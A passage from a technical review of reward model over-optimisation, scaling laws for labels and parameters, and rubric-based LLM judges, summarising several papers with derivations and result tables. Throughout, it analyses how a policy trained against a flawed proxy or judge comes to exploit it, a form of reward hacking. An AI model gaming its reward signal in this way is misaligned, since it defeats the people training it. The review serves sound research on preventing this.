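where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty). A larger $\beta$ makes the gold reward turn down sooner. Best-of-N sampling peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ would double the best achievable reward. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

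With reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. According to the formula, all the proxies give the same gold reward at a divergence of 1, and larger ones give more only as training continues past that point. Extra parameters helped mostly by postponing over-optimisation.

The effect of the number of labels was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than guessing, and this threshold was not much lower for larger proxies. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss on held-out pairs only from 0.686 to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Past the threshold, larger proxies generally gained more from additional labels.

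Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever mix of parameters and labels had produced that loss, but they found only weak evidence for this. If they were right, an exchange rate between parameters and labels measured on fixed answers would also hold in training.

Random noise can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then produces a gold gain equal to the proxy gain times

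$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

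Fresh labels should reduce this problem. If developers collect labels in $k$ rounds and retrain the proxy each time, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gold reward of $\beta d \log k$. This assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds, which the researchers didn't test.

### A limit set by the number of comparisons

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a formula for the number of labels, which Gao and colleagues did not have, by treating optimisation as a simple selection problem. Each answer in a large universe has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Annotators compare $M$ pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or future prompts.

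A base policy picks a relevant answer without knowing anything about rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. An informed policy sees the comparisons before it picks, but its average divergence from the base policy can't exceed $K$. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain $\Delta$ over the base policy satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The gain is therefore limited both by how far the policy may move and by how many comparisons it has learned from. The proof derives each limit separately.

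The ceiling from divergence uses a standard inequality, which holds for any quantity $f$ and any two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f].$$

Let $P$ describe the informed policy's choices and $Q$ the base policy's, and let $f$ be $t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen answer and $t$ is any positive number. The divergence is at most $K$. The base policy chooses without regard to reward, so its $R$ is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, for which $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{t(R-\mu)}]$ is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing everything by $t$ gives

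$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is true for every $t$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The ceiling from labels starts with a count. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and they reveal nothing about the rest, which are worth $\mu$ on average. The informed policy therefore can't do better than to pick the best of the compared answers that are relevant to the prompt. On average there are at most $2pM$ of these. Let $Z$ be the lead of the best one over $\mu$, or zero if none of them beats $\mu$. Since $e^{tZ}$ can't exceed 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over those answers,

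$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ obeys the same limit. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta \le \mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This has the same form as the inequality for divergence, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the smallest value is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

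Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons add very little once there are many of them. The table assumes that one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt. Its last column gives the number of answers beyond which the labels limit the gain. This is the point where the two ceilings meet, calculated with the usual expression for the divergence of best-of-N sampling.

| Comparisons | Highest possible gain | Answers per prompt at which labels become the limit |
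|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 2.87σ | About 160 |
| 300,000 | 3.58σ | About 1,600 |
| 3,000,000 | 4.17σ | About 16,000 |
| 30,000,000 | 4.69σ | About 160,000 |

Going from 300,000 to 3,000,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 0.59σ. A developer also has to let the policy move further to benefit from the extra comparisons, since $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. The ceiling levels off at high divergence, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, because the ceiling assumes the best possible use of the labels and their curves come from optimising a flawed proxy.

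Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to the ceiling when both $K$ and the number of comparisons are large. Their construction takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compares every pair, which reveals the full ranking. It guarantees a gain close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, which in the limit is at worst smaller than the ceiling by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$. However, the guarantee requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4, which takes 8 million comparisons when $p$ is 0.001. For most of the sizes in the table, the theory therefore gives an upper limit on the gain but no guarantee that a policy can come close to it.

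### Testing the limit with language models

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of the human, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 public chat prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 of these, then used it to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any level of optimisation.

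They fitted four curves, each with two free constants, to these peaks. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that each curve accounts for. To imitate reinforcement learning, they gave each sampled answer the weight it would have under the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem. Best-of-N sampling gave nearly the same fits.

| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
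| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B, exact labels | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. They are weaker evidence for the predicted curve, the square root of $\log M$, over plain $\log M$. The predicted curve fits better by a statistically significant margin for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies with exact labels, but $\log M$ fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only doubles as $M$ rises from 600 to 300,000. For a further tenfold increase in labels, the predicted curve implies another 30% of the gain seen across the experiment and $\log M$ implies 37%, so a developer would reach much the same decision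 with either.

The noisy labels came from the Bradley-Terry model, which makes more errors when two responses have similar rewards, and 34% of them differed from the exact labels. The curve kept the same shape, although the fit was looser. The shape also held even though the theory assumes that the gold rewards for each prompt are normally distributed, which was often not the case.

A simulated annotator leaves out some of the hardest problems with human labels. Its errors are random, whereas people can share a bias. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. A proxy and a gold model that are both language models may also overrate the same answers, which would make the proxy look safer than it is. The researchers reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a policy, so optimisation couldn't produce kinds of answers that were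 missing from the sample.

### Whether parameters could enter the formula

The limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because the proof covers every way of using the comparisons, including training an arbitrarily large reward model on them. Taken literally, this means that more labels raise the limit, while a larger reward model can only bring the gain closer to it.

Reward model size might still matter through $p$, though this is an interpretation that Aouad and colleagues don't test. They describe $p$ as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise from one prompt to another, and treat it as a property of the prompts and answers. But how far a label generalises also depends on the model that learns from it. After seeing annotators reject an overdose of bicarbonate, a small reward model might learn something about bicarbonate, while a larger one might learn to check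 that a full correction is safe before rewarding it.

If greater capacity raises $p$ in this way, parameters and labels are interchangeable, because the formula depends only on the product $pM$. With 300,000 comparisons, a model large enough to raise $p$ from 0.001 to 0.01 would lift the ceiling from 3.58σ to 4.17σ, as would collecting ten times as many labels. Both would have the same sharply diminishing returns.

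The main objection to the theory is that it treats all rewards as independent. Under that assumption, comparing two answers gives no information about any other answer, even a close paraphrase, whereas a reward model is useful because it can score answers that nobody has compared. Raising $p$ is at best a crude substitute for that ability. The published fits can't resolve the objection, because their two free constants absorb any effect of $p$. Fitting $p$ separately for each proxy size would be a more direct test.

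### Mistakes among the best answers

The formula also ignores where a reward model makes its mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show that this can matter more than how many it makes. They let $f$ be the function that turns an answer's gold reward into its proxy reward, and make two assumptions. Gold rewards under the starting policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which amounts to measuring quality by rank. And $f$ can reorder the answers but leaves the overall distribution of scores unchanged. The policy that best trades off reward against a KL penalty $\beta$ then has an average gold reward of

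$$\int_0^1 q(s)\,w(s)\,ds, \qquad \text{with weights } w(s) = \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv},$$

where $q(s)$ is the true quality of an answer that the proxy scores at $s$. The divergence from the starting policy depends only on $\beta$, so every proxy moves the policy equally far. But the exponential gives far more weight to the answers with high scores. When $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer scored 1 counts about 150 times as much as one scored 0.5.

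Suppose one proxy ranks all answers correctly except that it reverses the order within the worse half, and another reverses the order within the better half instead. Each orders 75% of random pairs correctly, so a test of judge accuracy wouldn't distinguish them. The formula gives the following chances that an answer from the trained policy beats one from the starting policy.

| KL penalty β | Divergence | No errors | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
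|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

Mistakes in scoring poor answers soon stop mattering, because the policy stops giving such answers. Mistakes in scoring good ones cause over-optimisation, and eventually the policy is hardly better than when it started. Because $f$ depends only on an answer's quality, the theory leaves out an important kind of error, in which a proxy gives different scores to two equally good answers, for example because it prefers longer ones.

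An untrained policy rarely writes good answers, so labels on its own answers give little information about good ones. Zhang and colleagues obtained strong answers from better models and used them to improve rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared two strong answers and revised the criteria based on the differences.

In one case, both answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind a girl's eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric included criteria for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and for noting that other nerves might be affected. One answer met both and the other met neither, so the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

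The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 medical prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini applying the rubrics. For comparison, they trained it with 8-billion-parameter scalar reward models that had learned from GPT-4.1's preferences. The table gives each trained policy's HealthBench score and its win rate against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family.

| Source of reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
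|---|---|---|
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric revised on one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubric revised on one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric revised on four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Rubric revised on four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |
| Labels on the policy's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
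| Labels on the stronger model's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both sets of labels | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Strong answers improved the rubrics but made the scalar reward model worse when it was trained only on them. Adding them to the policy's own answers raised the win rate and left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the scalar model learned superficial features of the stronger model's writing, which don't affect a rubric's score unless a criterion covers them. They acknowledge that scalar models can overcome this with far more training data, as Skywork's did with 26 million pairs.

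In longer training runs, policies trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics revised with varied strong answers declined much later. Revision also improved the rubrics' accuracy mostly on strong answers, as the theory predicts. Accuracy on pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen model rose from 40% to 48–49% after revision with four pairs, while accuracy on pairs from the weaker base model rose from 66% to 69–70%. The figures for strong answers are below 50% because the researchers counted ties as errors.

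GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and decided the win rates, so part of the improvement may reflect that model's preferences. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because physicians wrote those criteria. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of judge size, since the scalar models had 8 billion parameters and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-4.1-mini, the rubric judge.

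### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be poor at training a policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to answers sampled from the policy. A model that scores three typical answers at 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 may have them in the right order, but it gives the policy only a weak signal about which to favour.

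Their main theorem gives a minimum for the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The minimum grows in proportion to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3},$$

so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes it ten times longer. This applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. The researchers also prove, for a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each possible answer, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while a very inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model succeeds by giving one good answer a much higher score than everything else, even though it orders almost all the other answers wrongly.

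To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several proxy reward models, with another public reward model supplying the gold reward. They made one proxy by compressing the gold scores without changing their order, so it was 100% accurate but had a variance of 0.11. Among the ordinary proxies, the highest accuracy on the policy's own answers was 66%, and that proxy had a variance of 0.63. Training on the compressed proxy raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the ordinary proxies worked better than training on the gold reward.

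After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the increase in gold reward was 0.83. For accuracy on the policy's own answers it was −0.28, though the compressed proxy, which was built to be accurate but unhelpful, lowers that figure. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more over longer runs, because with an imperfect proxy the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

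A reward model can also suit one policy but not another, because it may separate the scores of their answers to different degrees. Any estimate of how many labels extra parameters can replace therefore depends on the policy too. The degree of separation matters less in best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores counts and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Larger judges can have this problem if they give nearly every answer full marks. GRPO should offset some of it, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences, but this doesn't help when every answer gets the same score. A rubric has no effect on training if all the answers meet the same criteria, as with the two medical answers that tied at 18. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, address this with a method from educational testing.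 They treat each verdict as evidence about an answer's overall quality, so criteria that better separate the current answers count for more. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this method scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO across four sets of tasks.

### How far theory covers rubrics

Aouad and colleagues' limit applies only to comparisons, but its proof implies that more detailed feedback on the same answers would not raise the ceiling from labels. That ceiling is the gold reward of the best relevant answer that annotators have seen. It would be no higher if they had given every answer an exact score, or written a critique that affected only that answer. In this model, such feedback can only bring a policy closer to the ceiling. A rubric is different because its criteria also apply to answers that nobody has seen, and the model's assumptions exclude feedback of that kind.

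Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, come closest to a theorem about how good a rubric is. They assume that training produces a policy that always satisfies the rubric and otherwise stays as close as possible to the starting policy. The trained policy is then the starting policy restricted to answers that satisfy the rubric. A developer can therefore find out which of two rubrics would produce the better policy by sampling answers from the starting policy and comparing the average quality of those that satisfy each rubric.

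For such a policy, the divergence is the logarithm of one over the share of answers that satisfy the rubric, or 4.6 if 1% do. In Aouad and colleagues' Gaussian model, a rubric that only the best 1% of answers satisfied would raise the average reward by about 2.7σ without any comparisons, while one that a random 1% satisfied would move the policy just as far without raising the average reward. The theorem makes rubrics comparable but doesn't predict how good a rubric any particular writer will produce. It also assumes a judge that never misreads an answer, so it can't be used to work out how many parameters the rubric saves. A policy can learn to exploit a judge that does make mistakes.

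Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked language models which rubric was better. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time when it read the rubrics and 91% when it compared answers written to satisfy them. People or models who review a rubric only by reading it may therefore miss criteria that would make the policy worse.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses part of the problem by deriving an exponential upper bound on the chance that a judge's combined verdicts pick the wrong answer. Minimising the bound means removing criteria that tend to favour the wrong answer and giving less weight to those that overlap. The result concerns accuracy on pairs of answers, which can leave out a lot, as Zhang and colleagues' two flawed proxies show.

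Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study how much faster a learner can improve when feedback contains more than a score. In one example, the learner must find a correct $L$-step solution, choosing each step from $S$ possibilities. Their measure of difficulty grows in proportion to the following quantities.

| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty | With 5 steps and 10 possibilities |
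|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $S \times L$ | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The full correct solution | Constant | 1 |

A rubric that checks each step would give roughly the feedback in the second row, as long as the learner sees the separate verdicts. Most reinforcement learning with rubrics adds up the verdicts before the learner sees them, and so loses much of this advantage. Xu and colleagues also assume the feedback is unbiased, and their theory doesn't cover over-optimisation.

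The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that Gupta and colleagues proved in 2025 that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward that the criteria fail to capture at all. The survey uses this result to argue against scalar reward models, but it applies equally to a rubric that stays the same throughout training. The proof shows only that such a reward exists, so a good rubric could still capture nearly everything that people want from an answer.

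## Tests on fixed answers: the same judge with a better rubric, more parameters or more computation

Theorems about rubrics take the rubric as given and assume that the judge never misreads an answer. In practice, rubric writers and judges both make mistakes. The most direct way to measure those mistakes is to hold a set of answers fixed and vary the judge's rubric, parameter count or computation. Because no policy trains on the scores, such tests can't detect over-optimisation. But they are easy enough to run that researchers can give many judges the same answers and see how much each change helps.

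### One set of pairs, three kinds of rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers from earlier datasets that recorded which answer people preferred. Over a third of the prompts are general chat, about half are coding, science or mathematics, and the rest test safety or the ability to follow detailed instructions. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each prompt, and a senior reviewer kept those they agreed on. Most finished rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. The annotators saw only the prompt, so that they couldn't just list whatever the better answer contained.

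Each judge then chose between the two answers under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which its choice matched the human preference.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from own to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
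| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

GPT-4o-mini is the oldest of these judges and probably one of the smallest. With human rubrics it scored 73.4%, 13 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro with its own rubrics. No other judge scored that high without human rubrics, so on these pairs a better rubric made up for any difference in capability among the judges tested. But human rubrics also raised Gemini 3 Pro to 82.5%, 9 points above GPT-4o-mini with the same rubrics.

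Whether the rubric replaces capability or adds to it depends partly on how one measures the difference. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-4o-mini by 17 percentage points without a rubric and by 9 with a human one, which suggests that the rubric replaces about half of the extra capability. But GPT-4o-mini makes 1.4 times as many mistakes as Gemini 3 Pro without a rubric and 1.5 times as many with one. By this measure, the rubric replaces none of the extra capability, because the better model makes about a third fewer mistakes in either case.

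The other six judges give stronger evidence that a better rubric can replace a more capable model. Their scores span 18.5 points without a rubric, but are within 3 points of each other with human rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest score of all without a rubric and the second highest with a human one. Gemini 3 Flash, the cheaper of the two Gemini models, did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro. Once a judge is good enough, further capability seems to add little to its ability to apply human criteria, and GPT-4o-mini apparently falls short of that level. The developers of most of these models haven't published their sizes, and the models come from different generations, so the table can't show how many extra parameters would match the gain from a rubric.

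### What the judges left out of their own rubrics

For every judge except DeepSeek-V3.2, writing its own rubric added less than 7 points. Using just two criteria picked at random from the human rubric worked far better, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring 75.4% and GPT-4o-mini 64.5%. With up to eight criteria, which usually means the whole rubric, they scored 85.3% and 72.7%. Two human criteria therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement from replacing a self-written rubric with a complete human one.

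Zhang and colleagues compared the human criteria with criteria generated by five methods. The generated rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Some of the unmatched criteria may still have been reasonable, because a match required the same constraint at the same level of detail.

In one published example, a user asked for Java code that would convert any SQL database query into a MongoDB query and "handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to admit this and say which cases it covered. The generated rubric required particular software libraries and a particular design, so the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything. In another example, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate.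 The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the generated rubric checked the arithmetic of an answer that had made up a rate.

In both cases the model wrote sensible criteria for the request as worded but missed that the request had a problem. Similarly, generated rubrics for unsafe requests often listed the content the user wanted and left out the requirement to refuse. Accuracy on the safety pairs was 25% to 39% with generated rubrics and 89% to 95% with human ones.

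The researchers also asked two people to judge 100 of the pairs, which gives an idea of how well a far better judge could do. People chose correctly 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics generated by Gemini. Gemini itself scored 83% and 54%. Replacing the model with a person raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points, and replacing the generated rubric with a human one raised it by about 30. Nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so it isn't clear whether the generated rubrics helped people a little or misled them.

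Even with human rubrics, the best judges got about 15% of the pairs wrong. In one case, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete, usable code that the rubric required, then chose that answer for its better explanation. In another, the prompt called for a screenplay about a real professional quarterback, but neither answer featured a real one. The judge counted the criteria each answer met and chose the answer with the higher total, even though its quarterback was invented. When two answers met every criterion, a judge made up another criterion to choose between them.

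Some of these errors come from the rubrics, not the judges. The human rubrics don't mark which criteria are essential or include a rule for ties, so even a more capable judge would have to guess. Marking the essential criteria would be an easy fix for the compensation problem, in which minor merits outweigh a critical failure.

### How much the choice of pairs matters

RubricBench's pairs are unusually difficult. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it met at least one of three criteria: the prompt had several requirements, some of them unstated; the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, better formatted, or more confident in tone; or models' reasoning about the answers contained at least two errors. *Rubricon* (2026), which tests a method of generating rubrics, attributes the low accuracy of every method on RubricBench to this deliberate selection.

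The scores without a rubric show how strong the selection of pairs was. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below chance, which would be very unlikely unless the judges' habits tended to lead them to the wrong answer on these pairs. Scalar reward models, which don't use a rubric, scored between 47% and 50%.

Selection of this kind can inflate the measured benefit of a rubric. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 ordinary pairs right without a rubric and 90 right with a human one, and the two sets of mistakes are unrelated. To make the test harder, a researcher keeps all 20 pairs that the judge got wrong without a rubric and only 20 of those it got right. The judge's accuracy is now 50% without a rubric but still about 90% with the human one. The measured benefit has grown from 10 points to 40, although neither the judge nor the rubric has changed. The gap between self-written and human rubrics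 would also grow if the rubric a judge writes tends to leave out what the judge overlooked in its original verdict.

The gap of 22 to 28 points is therefore probably larger than it would be on ordinary pairs. But a policy in training moves towards answers that its judge overrates, so a test made of misleading pairs may be more relevant to reinforcement learning than a random sample. Later work, such as *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), aims to close the gap.

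Generated criteria also helped little in an earlier, broader test. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways. GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters then used the checklists to judge answers. They compared 885 pairs from a collection partly designed to mislead judges, and scored another 250 answers individually from 1 to 5.

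The researchers expected checklists to help most when a judge was unsure, so they also tried using one only when the judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. On pairs, this gave a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist. Those 20 included all six kinds of checklist for GPT-4o, but none for four of the seven open models. On single answers, no combination improved significantly. Using no checklist was the worst option on pairs for six of the eight judges, but the small judges gained only slightly from having one.

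In this experiment, GPT-4o, which wrote the checklists, was much more capable than most of the judges, but its checklists didn't bring the small judges up to its level. It wrote them from the prompt alone, as RubricBench's judges did when they wrote their own rubrics. The judges also explained their reasoning before deciding when they had no checklist, so the checklists were compared with reasoned judgments rather than quick verdicts.

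Furuhashi and colleagues then removed items one at a time from checklists that had made a 7-billion-parameter judge agree less with people. Removing an item improved agreement in about 40% of cases, usually by very little. The researchers read the most harmful items and considered over 85% of them perfectly usable, and most of those overlapped with criteria that people had written. The human scores may partly explain these results, because the three experts who rated the single answers agreed only moderately with each other. When labels are inconsistent, a checklist that makes a judge more consistent can't raise its agreement with them by much.

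### When the rubric contains the answer

Checklists written from the prompt alone list what the judge should look for but often don't specify what is correct. Exams let researchers separate the two. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, most with a published marking guide. Two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered every question and marked all the answers, each at three levels of reasoning effort.

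The marks hardly depended on the judge. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in marks and differences between judges for 0.2%. More reasoning effort when answering raised GPT-5.6 Luna's marks by up to 14% of full marks, but more reasoning effort when judging changed the average mark a judge gave by less than 1%. The much more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same marks as the cheap judges.

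Lin then removed parts of the marking guide for 12 of the questions. Reliability here means the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between the answers, so it would be 1 if all the judges agreed on the mark for each answer.

| What the judges had besides the question | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, with criteria and mark levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
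| Neither | 0.628 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from giving the judges the official answer. Without it, they gave higher marks, though those that reasoned more stayed closer to the original marks. Removing it had no effect on questions that a judge could solve for itself, such as one in mathematics. On questions whose answers a judge could only look up, the gap in marks between better and worse answers shrank to about a third of its original size. This is good evidence that supplied knowledge substitutes for capability.

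However, no human examiner marked these answers, so the judges could all be wrong in the same way. The cheap judges are also far more capable than the small models in other studies. The essays received almost the same marks whatever guidance the judges had, which could mean that the essays were equally good or that no judge could tell them apart. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) suggests that the judge can be at fault, because in its tests weak judges could not tell expert human writing from a model's writing even with learned rubrics, while stronger judges could. A criterion about good prose cannot include the correct answer, so the mark depends on the judge's own taste.

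### Spending computation instead of parameters

A developer can also improve a judge by letting it write more before its verdict, or by asking for several verdicts and combining them. Both use more computation on every answer but need no additional parameters or labels.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a judge for this purpose, DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion parameters. It writes its own criteria, called principles, for each prompt, then criticises the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for giving the best answer the highest score. It writes different principles on each run, so a developer can run it many times and add up the scores. A second, scalar reward model can first discard the half of the runs that look least reliable. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

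| Number of runs | All runs counted | Least reliable half discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 71.3 on the same benchmarks, and a scalar reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 70.5. The researchers also trained larger judges, with up to 671 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. There, 32 runs of the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as a single run of the largest judge, which has about 25 times as many parameters. Eight runs of the smaller judge, with the unreliable half discarded, did best.

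Repeated runs of the smaller judge take more computation than one run of the largest judge, though. The largest judge, built on DeepSeek-V3, uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each word fragment it reads or writes. For texts of the same length, 32 runs of the 27-billion-parameter judge therefore take about 23 times as much computation as one run of the largest judge, and 8 runs take about 6 times as much. The smaller judge does need less memory, which matters to a developer with limited hardware.

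Additional runs soon stop helping because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. If the error in each score has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two runs have correlation $\rho$, then the average of $k$ runs has an error with variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

When $\rho$ is 0.5, averaging eight runs reduces the variance to 56% of its original value and averaging 32 reduces it to 52%, but no number of runs can reduce it below 50%. Averaging removes errors that vary randomly between runs, but not errors that the judge repeats on every run.

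On RubricBench, sampling more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled 4 of its own rubrics for each prompt and 46.8% when it sampled 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% throughout. Asking the judges to revise their rubrics repeatedly didn't help either. A judge that doesn't notice a request is impossible will probably leave that out of all 32 rubrics. DeepSeek-GRM may have gained more from sampling because its training rewarded principles that led to correct verdicts, though the pairs it judged were also less misleading.

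Without principles, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on a single run with the most probable wording fell from 69.9 to 67.5. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how much a weaker judge could gain from better principles. Gemma-2-27B, the model from which they later built DeepSeek-GRM, scored 59.1% on a set of difficult chat pairs without principles and 64.0% with its own. With GPT-4o's principles, filtered to keep those that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict, it scored 68.0%. The filtering required the correct verdicts, so this last figure overstates what a developer could achieve on new pairs. Even so, it was 8 points below GPT-4o's score without principles.

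Written criteria and repeated runs also didn't always beat a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number. On problems with checkable answers, a scalar model that the team trained from the same base model scored 66.7%, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2% with 32 runs, after discarding the unreliable half of them.

### Rubrics, references and reasoning at measured cost

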